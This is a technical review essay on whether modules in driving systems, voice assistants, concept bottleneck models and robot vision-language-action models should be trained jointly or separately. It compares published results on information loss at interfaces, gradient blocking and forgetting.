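In the steering example, suppose the noise variance is 0.05 on the training data and 0.25 on new data. Training on the estimates then gives k ≈ 0.95 instead of 0.8, and the error on new data is about 0.229. The error would be 0.25 without training on the estimates and 0.20 if the training noise matched the noise on new data, so the mismatch removes more than half of the possible benefit.

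Valeo4Cast trained its detector on only 10% of the training set. Most of MTR's training inputs therefore came from scans the detector had not trained on, so their errors were probably closer to those at test time. The team presents the small training set as a limitation and expects more detector training to improve the forecasts. It may, but a detector trained on all the scans would produce unrealistically good outputs on them. Engineers could avoid this by splitting the data into parts and processing each part with a detector trained only on the others. The planner would then learn from realistic errors, and the final detector could still train on all the data.

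The effect of fine-tuning may also depend on the forecaster's design. Xu and colleagues suggest that the conventional models in their nuScenes study were not built to handle missing or false objects, and LaPred has a relatively simple forecasting component. MTR is larger, and the team fine-tuned it for about 12 hours on eight powerful processors. Without a test of both forecasters on the same detections, it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

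### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Researchers kept moving towards joint training despite the competition result, and Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to concern about accumulating errors. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), another survey, adds that end-to-end models can drop the tracker and share detailed features between detection and forecasting. But fine-tuning a forecaster on predicted tracks already addresses part of the error accumulation.

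More recent experiments have not settled the matter, partly because their modular baselines are weak. *Li-ViP3D++* (Halinkovic, Masarykova and colleagues, 2026) compared several jointly trained systems with a pipeline on nuScenes. The pipeline combined a detector with a Kalman filter, a standard method for extrapolating an object's motion from noisy measurements, and had no learned forecaster, let alone one fine-tuned on the detector's outputs.

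| System | Training | Average distance error | End-to-end prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and Kalman filter | Modular | 2.07 m | 0.191 |
| ViP3D, retrained | Joint | 1.52 m | 0.236 |
| Li-ViP3D | Joint | 1.45 m | 0.250 |
| Li-ViP3D++ | Joint | 1.11 m | 0.505 |

End-to-end prediction accuracy, like forecasting precision, accounts for false detections. All three joint systems beat the pipeline on both measures. However, the published version of ViP3D had an average distance error of 2.03 metres, hardly better than the pipeline's 2.07. Halinkovic and colleagues reduced ViP3D's error to 1.52 metres by retraining the same design with their own setup, and they report no similar effort for the pipeline. Nearly all of ViP3D's lead in distance error may come from better training, which a modular system could also have received.

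The largest improvement in accuracy is between two systems that both use joint training, Li-ViP3D and Li-ViP3D++. Both combine camera images with lidar, but Li-ViP3D++ samples and weights the two sources differently for each object. This doubled the accuracy, mainly because the share of false detections fell from 22.1% to 6.9%. Fewer false detections would also help a separately trained forecaster.

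Halinkovic and colleagues also repeated the map test, with the same outcome for ViP3D. Its accuracy was 0.236 with a map and 0.239 when a module that needed no map replaced that part of the system. Lowering the camera resolution reduced ViP3D's accuracy from 0.236 to 0.148, a loss of 37%, while Li-ViP3D++ lost only 6%, falling from 0.505 to 0.477. Both systems were trained jointly, so joint training can't explain the difference, but the lidar in Li-ViP3D++ can, because its measurements don't depend on camera resolution.

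## What passes between modules: labels, probabilities or features

The lidar in Li-ViP3D++ supplied information that its cameras could not. A system can also lose information it already has when one module passes its output to the next. A speech recogniser may compute a probability of 55% for one name and 45% for another, yet pass on only the more likely name. The module that acts on the name then receives the same input as if the recogniser had been certain.

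A theorem called the data-processing inequality covers all such losses. If the recogniser computes probabilities p from the sound x, and then picks a label from p, neither step can add information about the correct action t:

I(t; label) ≤ I(t; p) ≤ I(t; x)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds however engineers train the modules. Joint training can change which information gets from x into p, but it can't recover what a later step discards. The inequality limits what the best possible downstream module can do, but a real module has to learn to use its inputs and may do worse with a rich description than with a simple one.

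### When to ask the user

Suppose a voice assistant sends money to either Anna or Hanna, who receive payments equally often. The recogniser assigns its more likely name a probability of 99% on 80% of requests and 55% on the rest. These probabilities are calibrated, so that name is correct 99% of the time in the first group and 55% of the time in the second. A payment to the wrong person counts as a loss of 10. A clarifying question counts as a loss of 1 and always establishes the right name.

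If the assistant receives only the likelier name, it has to treat all requests alike. Acting on every request has an average cost of

10 × (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.45) = 0.98

which is slightly better than always asking, at a cost of 1. If the assistant also receives the probability p, it should ask whenever 10 × (1 − p) is more than 1, so whenever p is below 0.9. It then acts on the clear requests and asks about the doubtful ones:

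10 × 0.8 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.28

The same recogniser is used whether it outputs the name alone or the name with its probability, and no gradient crosses the interface in either case. The name alone carries 0.54 bits of information about the right payee, and adding the probability raises this to 0.74 bits. Replacing the exact probability with a "sure" or "unsure" flag leads the assistant to the same decisions.

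Now suppose the user walks into a noisy street, and the share of doubtful requests rises from 20% to 50%. An assistant that still acts on every name has a loss of 2.30, while one that receives the probabilities has a loss of 0.55. Passing probabilities reduces both the loss under noise and how much the loss rises from clean input. Changing the interface alone can therefore make a modular system more robust, and the hidden vectors in Yang and colleagues' joint dialogue model may have helped in the same way.

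All this depends on the recogniser being calibrated. If it outputs 95% for the doubtful requests, the assistant never asks, and its loss in the original conditions goes back to 0.98. A recogniser calibrated in a quiet room may well be overconfident in the street.

### Human concepts as the interface

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained the same pair of modules in three ways, which makes their study unusually useful for separating the effects of inputs from those of the gradient. The upstream module predicts concepts that people have named, and the downstream module predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. In one task, the modules grade the severity of arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3, using ten clinical signs such as bone spurs as the concepts. In the other, they identify the species of a bird in a photograph from 200 options, using 112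 attributes such as wing colour.

In independent training, the downstream module learns from the correct concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the finished upstream module's predictions. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of both modules' losses, where λ is the weight on the concept loss. A standard model with the same architecture ignores the concept labels (λ = 0), so Koh and colleagues measured its concept error using a simple classifier on its internal activations.

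| Training | Severity error, X-rays | Concept error, X-rays | Species error, birds | Concept error, birds | Species error, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% | 62.7% |

The sequential and joint models pass on the same kind of scores, so the difference between their errors approximates the effect of the gradient alone. On X-rays, their errors did not differ. On birds, joint training reduced species error by 4.4 points without increasing concept error.

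The last column comes from a robustness test in which Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds, so the robins might all appear on grass. Joint training's lead over sequential training shrank to 1.4 points, which is within the variation between training runs. All three concept models did far better than the standard one.

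Koh and colleagues explain that many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds during training and the background is a poor predictor of it. The protection against background changes came from the concept labels, and whether the decision gradient reached the upstream module made little difference. Koh and colleagues also warn that the benefit might not extend to other concepts or other changes to the images.

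A narrow interface can also make learning easier. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which everything is linear and the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. With many training examples, the excess error of independent training, divided by that of a direct model, is at most

(k/d × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concepts and the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the ratio is at most 0.1. In practice, the sequential X-ray model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard one.

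### Corrections that make things worse

People can correct an interface if they can read it. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist who replaces predicted concepts with the correct ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were correct, the independent model did best because its downstream module had learned from correct concepts, while the other two models had learned from predicted ones, which are distributed differently.

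Some joint models did not benefit from corrections. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01 on X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with correct ones slightly increased the error. This is co-adaptation, in which two modules come to rely on each other's peculiarities so that neither works well with a replacement. The downstream module had learned to interpret this particular upstream module's output, not the correct values.

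The joint bird model didn't benefit from corrections either, although its concepts were the most accurate of all. This was partly because it passed on unbounded scores, so Koh and colleagues had to guess which score should stand for "certainly yes". A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its species error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. A company that plans to replace its detector later would need to test how its decision module responds to corrected inputs, since neither concept accuracy nor task accuracy measures this.

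### Scores that carry hidden information

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found a related problem on the same X-ray data. Its models could pass on only one concept at a time, such as bone spurs. One clinical sign doesn't determine the severity of arthritis, so even a model given the sign's true value makes sizeable errors. The independent and sequential models made errors of about the same size. The joint model made much smaller ones, which is possible only if its upstream module used the bone-spur score to pass on other information about severity, a problem researchers call leakage.

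The decision gradient encourages leakage, but leakage can also happen without it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes an artificial task in which the true concepts predict the answer with 74.5% accuracy. The upstream module, trained only on concepts, predicted the correct concept 87% of the time. A downstream module that received its scores predicted the answer with 95.9% accuracy. Inputs with the same concept can have different scores, and the downstream module used these differences to locate each input.

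The voice assistant also benefits from this, because a probability carries more information than a name. But anyone can check a calibrated probability against recorded outcomes, whereas the meaning of leaked information depends entirely on how the downstream module learned to use it. If a new camera or hospital changes the scores slightly without changing the predicted concepts, the final answer may change for no visible reason.

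*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) presents sequential training as a compromise that avoids the mismatch between correct and predicted concepts and reduces leakage. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) says that sequential training produces more robust concepts and joint training produces more accurate answers. However, the artificial task shows that sequential training doesn't eliminate leakage. Hard labels would remove most of it, but they would also remove the confidence information an assistant uses to decide when to ask.

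### Transcripts and direct speech models

Many voice assistants are cascades, in which a recogniser writes a transcript and a language model responds to it. A direct speech model instead feeds learned features of the sound into the language model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, applies the data-processing inequality to this choice. With A for the audio, T for the transcript and Y for the right answer, the transcript loses

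I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

This should be close to zero when the task is to name a news story's topic, and larger when the task is to detect sarcasm.

A fair comparison between a cascade and a direct model needs the same language model in both. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) came close in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*. Their cascade joined the recogniser Whisper to the language model Qwen2.5, and their direct model was Qwen2.5-Omni, from the same family and in the same sizes. They fine-tuned both on the same written commands, then added babble, the sound of several people talking at once, to the audio. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, compared the same kinds of system without fine-tuning, using 1,500 synthesised questions and various background noises.

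The table shows the results, in percent, for language models with seven billion weights. In the noisy columns, the babble was as loud as the speaker, and the noise in the Korean test had ten times the speaker's power.

| Task | Cascade, clean | Cascade, noisy | Direct, clean | Direct, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home commands, all parts correct | 98.3 | 60.2 | 99.3 | 65.8 |
| Intent of a request | 82.0 | 26.1 | 86.0 | 33.3 |
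| Details such as dates and names (F1) | 59.8 | 20.7 | 65.1 | 22.4 |
| Function calls for a home device | 89.7 | 44.8 | 90.2 | 55.3 |
| Answers to Korean questions | 72.3 | 45.6 | 76.1 | 55.5 |

The direct model scored higher in every row, and noise lowered its score less in all but one. The exception was details, where the direct model lost 42.7 points and the cascade lost 39.2. With the smaller language models, the cascade scored slightly higher on details in heavy noise. In one example, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade tried to switch off the feet, while the direct model turned down the heating. In another, Whisper transcribed a request for rap music correctly, but the direct model chose rock.

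The Korean results also illustrate the data-processing inequality. Jung and Choi gave the same transcripts to four language models, the largest with 32 billion weights. In the heaviest noise, all four kept between 63% and 71% of the F1 score they had with correct text. Stronger models gave better answers overall but could recover little of what the transcript had lost. Telling the models that the transcript might contain errors did not help either, and it reduced one model's accuracy by 3.5 points. The warning was the same for every question, so it couldn't show which words were doubtful. The recogniser's probabilities might have shown this, but none of these cascades passed them on.

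Fine-tuning the parts that process sound can't explain the direct model's lead, because Choi and colleagues froze those parts and Jung and Choi did no fine-tuning. But Qwen2.5-Omni's developers had already trained its audio and language parts to work together, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the interface. The cascade also didn't use the remedy from the previous section, since its language model was trained on correct text instead of Whisper's transcripts.

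Billa found the opposite under noise. With babble as loud as the speaker, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points on tasks that should need only a transcript. Four direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of these tasks, sentiment and common-sense questions. On sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash led the cascade by two points with clean recordings but trailed it by 5.6 points with noise. Billa paired three of the direct models with cascades that used the same language model, but the cascade in these noise results used a different one.

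Billa credits the cascade's resilience to Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. But Choi and colleagues also used Whisper and their cascade lost, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the direct models. How well a model's audio part handles noise may matter more than whether it passes on text or features. The tasks also differ, and a system can still identify a news story's topic when a few words are wrong, while a single wrong word can make a short command fail. On clean speech, replacing Whisper with a much smaller version lowered the score of Billa's cascade by at most 0.7 points on the five classification tasks, but by 2.6 points on open-ended trivia questions.

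A direct model can lose more information than a transcript does, even without added noise. In *AzeroS* (2026), systems from the Qwen2.5 family scored 77.5 on a benchmark of spoken questions when given the correct text, 76.1 as a cascade and 72.9 as a direct model. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 speech-translation systems and found cascades the most reliable overall, although some recent direct models matched or beat them. The comparison did not hold the language model fixed.

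A wide interface may also carry mostly text. Billa took two direct models and removed the directions in their activations that predicted the words, and accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy much less on most tasks. The models still contained information about pitch and loudness but made little use of it. When recognising emotions in television dialogue, the three direct models with public weights scored between 30% and 44%, while the cascade with Qwen2.5 scored 52% from the words alone.

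### Links between driving modules

Driving systems have more interfaces than voice assistants, and Wang and colleagues warn that badly designed interfaces can lose information or make modules incompatible. In *PARA-Drive* (2024), Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues tested this by adding and removing links between modules in UniAD. They trained every variant jointly on nuScenes, compared its planned path for the next three seconds with the human driver's actual path, and checked whether following the plan would have caused a collision.

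In UniAD, the motion forecaster receives learned queries from the mapping module, and a final step adjusts the plan to avoid areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied. Weng and colleagues found that both links made planning worse. Removing them reduced the average collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13% and the average path error from 0.83 to 0.53 metres. They attribute the first link's effect to noise in the map queries, but restoring that link with cleaner queries still gave worse results (0.19% and 0.68 metres) than leaving it out. Joint training did not teach the forecaster to ignore the map, or the mapping module to send something more useful, although in principle it could have.

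The planner also reads a shared bird's-eye view, a grid of learned features that describes the surroundings from above. With this grid available, most other links made little difference. Weng and colleagues then stopped the planner from reading the grid, so it received only a command such as "turn left" and the output of one other module. That output was either compact, such as boxes or a drawn map, or a set of learned queries.

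| Module linked to the planner | Compact output: collisions, path error | Learned queries: collisions, path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.88%, 4.66 m | 5.88%, 4.66 m |
| Motion forecaster | 0.97%, 1.10 m | 0.14%, 0.54 m |
| Mapping | 1.22%, 1.59 m | 0.20%, 0.58 m |
| Occupancy | 1.85%, 3.26 m | 0.38%, 0.78 m |

Learned queries were much better in every row, and those from the forecaster almost made up for the missing grid. Mapping queries can apparently carry information beyond the map, like the leaky bone-spur score. The planning loss may also train the upstream module more effectively through queries than through boxes, so the table doesn't show whether the gain comes from a wider interface or stronger gradient coupling. A stop-gradient on each link would have separated the two effects.

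The final design, PARA-Drive, keeps only the shared grid and has no links between modules. Engineers can switch off the other modules while the car is driving and leave only the planner running, which makes the system almost three times as fast as UniAD. But training them still matters. Without the occupancy module's training, the collision rate of this kind of design rose from 0.20% to 0.64%, even though the planner never received that module's output. As with the line-slope labels in three-image parity, the extra losses trained the shared part to extract useful features.

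PARA-Drive's collision rate was 0.17% and its path error 0.56 metres, both lower than UniAD's. But AD-MLP, a simple network whose only input is the car's own motion, achieved 0.20% and 0.56 metres. Most of the recordings show a car going straight ahead, which needs little perception. On turns and lane changes, AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.94% and PARA-Drive's was 0.14%. Weng and colleagues tested only on recordings, where a bad plan doesn't change what happens next, and did not add sensor faults.

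In the parallel design, the planner doesn't use the tracker's boxes, so errors in them can't affect the plan. But an error in the shared grid can affect the plan and the boxes at once. A safety check based on the boxes may then miss the errors that make the plan dangerous.

### Explicit outputs in commercial systems

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) now favours fewer, larger models over many specialised modules, which it calls "modular spaghetti". Waymo still objects to a single network from pixels to steering, and it uses a separate checking layer that can block any planned path that breaks physical limits or traffic laws. According to Waymo's 2025 account, besides supporting such checks, explicit objects and road elements make large simulations more efficient and provide clear feedback for judging and training the driving model.

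Waymo calls the checking layer independent, but in the 2025 account the main model also produces signals that the layer uses for validation. If the layer relies heavily on these signals, both it and the planner could miss an obstacle that is absent from the shared features. Waymo doesn't report how often the layer blocks a path or whether it has its own perception system.

Bosch, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, also keeps separate blocks for perception, sensor fusion and planning. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida reports that Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of Bosch Mobility, says engineers can train these blocks end to end while the interfaces between them adapt. Pillin gave no clear answer when an audience member asked how interpretable those interfaces were. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida that such systems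 need a middle layer that people can "wiretap".

If the interface adapts during training, a block can keep the name "perception" while producing outputs that the planner can use but people can no longer interpret, as happened with the X-ray concepts. Engineers could check for this with a test like the one Koh and colleagues used, giving the planner the correct objects and seeing whether it drives better.

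## Blocking the decision gradient in robot models

Weng and colleagues rearranged the links between driving modules but trained every version jointly. Robotics researchers have blocked the decision gradient in vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the spoon in the bin". The upstream module, called the backbone, is a vision-language model already trained on web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them. The downstream module, called the action module, is usually a smaller network that starts from random weights and learns to turn the backbone's features into movements.

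Engineers can put a stop-gradient between the pretrained backbone and the action module to keep the action loss from training the backbone, but leaving it out could work better or worse. The backbone has never controlled an arm, so the action loss might train it to locate a drawer handle to the centimetre, but might also overwrite what the backbone learned about spoons in pretraining. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed in simulation that this pretrained knowledge is valuable to a robot. Success fell by 22 to 29 points on three benchmarks, with two kinds of action module, when the whole model was trained from scratch instead of starting from a pretrained backbone.

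### How knowledge insulation works

In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence proposed blocking the gradient and giving the backbone a different way to learn about actions. They started from the company's π0 model, which adds an action module with 300 million weights to the PaliGemma backbone.

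The action module plans 50 movements at a time by flow matching. In training, it receives a mixture of the correct movement a and random noise ω,

a_τ = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

and learns to predict ω − a. Suppose the correct joint movement is 10 degrees, the noise is 2 and τ is 0.25. The module then receives 4 and should predict −8. In use, it starts from pure noise and subtracts its predictions in a few small steps until only a movement remains.

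To find out what is in front of the robot, the action module reads the backbone through attention. Each planned movement has a query q, and each image patch or word in the backbone has a key k and a value v, all of them lists of learned numbers. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the action module takes in:

weights = softmax(q · k)

input = sum of weights × v

Suppose the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of a spoon. With full coupling, the action loss can change the query, so that the module attends more to the spoon. It can also change the key, so that the spoon's patch stands out more, and the value, so that the patch carries a more precise position. Keys and values come from the backbone, which uses the same weights to process language. Knowledge insulation therefore puts a stop-gradient, written sg, on both:

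weights = softmax(q · sg(k))

input = sum of weights × sg(v)

The action loss now trains only the action module. To teach the backbone about movement, Driess and colleagues convert the correct movements into tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text. Their converter, FAST, compresses each movement over time and encodes the result in a small vocabulary. The backbone learns to predict these tokens one after another, as it would predict words. Engineers discard the token predictions once training is over, and the action module never sees the correct tokens, since it could otherwise copy the answer. The backbone also keeps practising on web data, such as image captions and questions about pictures. The two parts then learn from separate losses:

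backbone: L_text + L_tokens

action module: L_flow

The backbone learns from the correct actions even though no gradient crosses the interface, which distinguishes this method from the usual modular training. An ordinary obstacle detector learns only from labelled obstacles. The equivalent here would be to train it to predict when a human driver would brake as well. Driess and colleagues consider the stop-gradient sensible only in combination with a loss for predicting actions. Their experiment therefore compares teaching the backbone about actions through tokens alone with teaching it through both tokens and the action module.

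### Results with and without the stop-gradient

The main versions differ in what the backbone learns from.

| Version | Action tokens train the backbone | Action module's loss trains the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | Yes |
| Coupled training with tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge insulation | Yes | No |
| Frozen backbone | No | No |

Only the two middle rows isolate the effect of the gradient. In one test, a real robot arm in an unfamiliar room had to open a drawer, put three objects inside and close it. The insulated model scored highest. Both π0 and the coupled model with tokens had trouble following the instructions. The frozen backbone scored 0%, which Driess and colleagues attribute to its features lacking the information a robot needs.

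Blocking the gradient mattered less in a task where an arm sorted twelve objects from a table into bins for dishes and rubbish. The coupled model also did well when the training data came from a single kind of robot, but it completed less of the task when the data came from many kinds. Web data provided some of the same protection as the stop-gradient. The coupled model also followed instructions well when it kept training on captions and questions from the web, but without them its instruction following suffered more than the insulated model's.

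The insulated model also learned faster than π0, which needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level on the sorting task. π0 lacks both the stop-gradient and the token loss, but the token loss probably explains most of the speed-up, because a model trained on tokens alone learned as quickly as the insulated one. The token loss adds about 20% to the computation during training. A model that also acts through tokens is slow in use, because it needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, and it took twice as long to clear the table.

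Each model had only ten attempts at each real-world task, so small differences may be due to chance. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with a real arm, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On the longest tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the insulated model succeeded in 85.8% of trials and π0 in 85.2%, while OpenVLA-OFT, which does not use insulation, succeeded in 94.5%. Insulation showed the clearest advantage when the robot had to choose between objects according to an instruction.

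### Why the action gradient may cause forgetting

Driess and colleagues blame the action module's random starting weights. Until the module works, the gradients it sends to the backbone are partly arbitrary, as in Glasmachers' chains of untrained modules. One of their comparisons supports this explanation, in which a model that generated movements with the backbone's own weights and only small new layers followed instructions better than π0.

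Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, offers another explanation, based on the shape of the gradient. The gradient for a layer's weights is a table of numbers, which a singular value decomposition splits into separate patterns of change. Each pattern has a strength σ. The share of the gradient's energy in the k strongest patterns is

κ_k = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (sum of all σ²)

In one layer of PaliGemma 2, the top 20 patterns held more than 92% of the energy of the action gradient, but only about 38% of the energy of the gradient from answering questions. A movement in this task consists of seven numbers per time step, while a language model chooses each token from about 257,000. Singh argues that the action loss therefore keeps pushing the backbone in a few directions and overwrites features needed for language.

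Without practice on web data, 1,500 steps of coupled training nearly doubled the backbone's loss on questions about pictures, from 0.39 to 0.78. The proposed remedy, AEGIS, keeps the coupling but removes the part of each correction that conflicts with the old knowledge. Before robot training, it records the mean and variance of each layer's activations on 3,000 picture questions. During training, it measures how far the activations have moved from these values and computes a second gradient, h, for reducing the difference. If a step along the action gradient g would increase the difference, which is the case when g · h is negative, AEGIS replaces g with

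g_new = g − (g · h / h · h) × h

For example, if g = (3, −1) and h = (0, 2), then g · h = −2 and h · h = 4, so the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The backbone still learns from the first component, but the second component no longer moves it away from the recorded values.

Singh compared this with plain coupling, with a stop-gradient plus action tokens, and with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 questions that require outside knowledge.

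| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before robot training | 60.15 |
| Coupled | 57.36 |
| Coupled, with LoRA | 59.32 |
| Stop-gradient and action tokens | 59.61 |
| Coupled, with AEGIS | 60.23 |

About half of the layers had a conflict at any given step, but AEGIS removed only 0.62% of the gradient's energy on average. The gradient must have stayed almost as concentrated as before, yet the model kept its accuracy, so concentration alone is an incomplete explanation. The outcome seems to depend on whether the few strong directions coincide with those the old knowledge relies on.

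AEGIS lowered the action loss about as fast as plain coupling, while the stop-gradient version ended with a higher action loss. Singh attributes the higher loss to cutting the gradient, but trained the backbone of the stop-gradient version at a quarter of the learning rate, which may account for some of the difference. Singh also never tested a model on a robot, real or simulated, so it is unclear whether a lower action loss or a few more points of accuracy on questions about pictures would make a robot more reliable.

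Lin and colleagues found a similar benefit from gentler updates earlier in training, when they adapted the backbone with questions about robot scenes before adding an action module. LoRA gave the robot a better starting point than updating all the weights did. That phase had no action gradient, so a backbone can evidently lose useful features for other reasons too.

### How much the backbone needs to adapt

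Freezing the backbone is the best way to preserve its old knowledge, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *VLM4VLA* how much performance a robot would lose. They attached an action module with less than 1% as many weights as the backbone to several vision-language models and trained everything on the action loss. They then froze only the vision encoder, the part of the backbone that processes images, and repeated the training. SimplerEnv-Bridge measures success on four simulated pick-and-place tasks, and Calvin measures how many of five consecutive tasks the robot completes.

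| Backbone | SimplerEnv-Bridge, all trained | SimplerEnv-Bridge, encoder frozen | Calvin, all trained | Calvin, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 48.0% | 24.0% | 3.86 | 2.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8% | 25.5% | 4.06 | 2.82 |
| PaliGemma | 55.3% | 13.3% | 3.51 | 0.50 |

Freezing the encoder lowered scores on SimplerEnv-Bridge by 21 to 42 points. The number of trainable weights can't explain the drop, because the larger Qwen model with a frozen encoder still had 7.6 billion trainable weights and did much worse than the fully trained smaller one. Freezing the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made little difference.

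To test whether the encoder was just unfamiliar with simulated pictures, Zhang and colleagues first trained another backbone, Qwen3-VL 4B, to predict action tokens from photographs of real robots, much as in knowledge insulation. They then froze the encoder and trained the rest on the action loss. Success was 45.7%, compared with 27.6% for an encoder that had never learned from actions and 28.0% when only the language part had learned from the tokens. The encoder therefore needed information about actions, and tokens could supply much of it.

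Training on tokens may not teach the encoder everything it needs. When the action loss also trained the encoder that had learned from tokens, success reached 59.4%, nearly 14 points higher than with that encoder frozen. Some of this gain may come from the action gradient, but a frozen encoder can't learn anything further, while one insulated from that gradient would keep learning from tokens. Each score also comes from 96 trials at the best checkpoint, so the true difference could be considerably smaller or larger.

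These results also show a weakness in Singh's comparison. Singh froze the vision encoder in every version, so the experiment did not test adapting the part of the backbone that would have benefited most from it.

### Coupled and insulated connectors on the same data

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of training on real two-armed robots. The models learned to imitate 7,000 hours of recorded human demonstrations, a method called behaviour cloning. They shared the same backbone (Gemma 3, with four billion weights) and action module (42 million weights) but differed in the connector between the two. The robots threw bottles into a bin, loaded plates into a rack and turned mugs upright, with 50 trials per task.

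| Connector | Action module's loss trains the backbone | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Attention, with action tokens and a stop-gradient | No | 3.6% | 32.6% |
| Pooled features | Yes | 32.8% | 61.4% |

The attention connectors let the action module read the features of individual image patches and words, much as in π0. The pooled connector compresses these features into eight lists of 512 numbers, which then scale and shift the activations throughout the action module. The pooled connector did best by a wide margin, even though the action loss trained the backbone. Allshire and colleagues conclude that action gradients are compatible with a pretrained backbone if the interface is suitable.

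Allshire and colleagues did not report an insulated version of the pooled connector, so the table doesn't show whether it worked because of its gradient or despite it. The first two rows don't isolate the gradient's effect either, since the insulated model also had the token loss. A coupled attention model with tokens, like the one Driess and colleagues tested, would have shown how much of the improvement from 11.7% to 32.6% came from the stop-gradient.

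Allshire and colleagues also reduced the random variation in the action gradient. In the flow-matching example, a movement of 10 degrees has a target of −8 when the noise is 2 and −13 when the noise is −3, so the same demonstration produces a different correction to the backbone each time. They ran the small action module on eight noise values for every pass through the backbone and averaged the corrections, which lengthened a training step by about 1.5%. Some of the harm that other researchers attribute to coupling may come from this variation. If so, averaging would be an alternative to cutting the gradient.

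Driess, Zhang and Allshire and their colleagues all found that freezing the backbone, or its vision encoder, made performance much worse. Driess and Allshire and their colleagues also agree that training the backbone through attention with only the action loss works poorly. They disagree about whether the gradient has to be cut, perhaps partly because their tasks differed. The robot with the drawer had to pick out the objects named in an instruction, so forgetting words hurt its performance. Turning mugs upright takes precise movements but little language. Allshire and colleagues also trained a policy with separate image and text encoders instead of a vision-language model, and it made slightly more progress (67.5%) than their best model that used one. If pretrained language knowledge contributed so little to these tasks, losing some of it would hardly have lowered the scores.

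The size of the new action module may also matter, though a larger one did no visible harm in one comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained their whole backbone through a very small action module and still got good results, perhaps because the gradient passed through few random weights. They trained a π0-style model on PaliGemma in the same way, with a larger action module. This model succeeded in 60.4% of trials on SimplerEnv-Bridge, against 55.3% for the one with the small module, and the two were almost equal on Calvin.

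### Dependence between backbone and action module

Coupling might also make the modules dependent on each other. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, looked for signs of this in two families of published models. They describe the backbones of π0 and its successor π0.5 as trained together with the action module during pretraining, and those of Nvidia's GR00T models as kept largely frozen. They fine-tuned each model on new tasks twice, once with all weights trainable and once with the backbone frozen. The table shows the best success rates on short tasks (LIBERO-Spatial) and long ones (LIBERO-Long).

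| Model | Short tasks, all trained | Short tasks, backbone frozen | Long tasks, all trained | Long tasks, backbone frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 97.7% | 74.8% | 85.0% | 29.5% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 74.0% | 98.0% | 47.2% |
| GR00T N1 | 84.2% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 98.8% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 97.2% | 92.8% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.2% | 96.8% | 89.8% | 91.0% |

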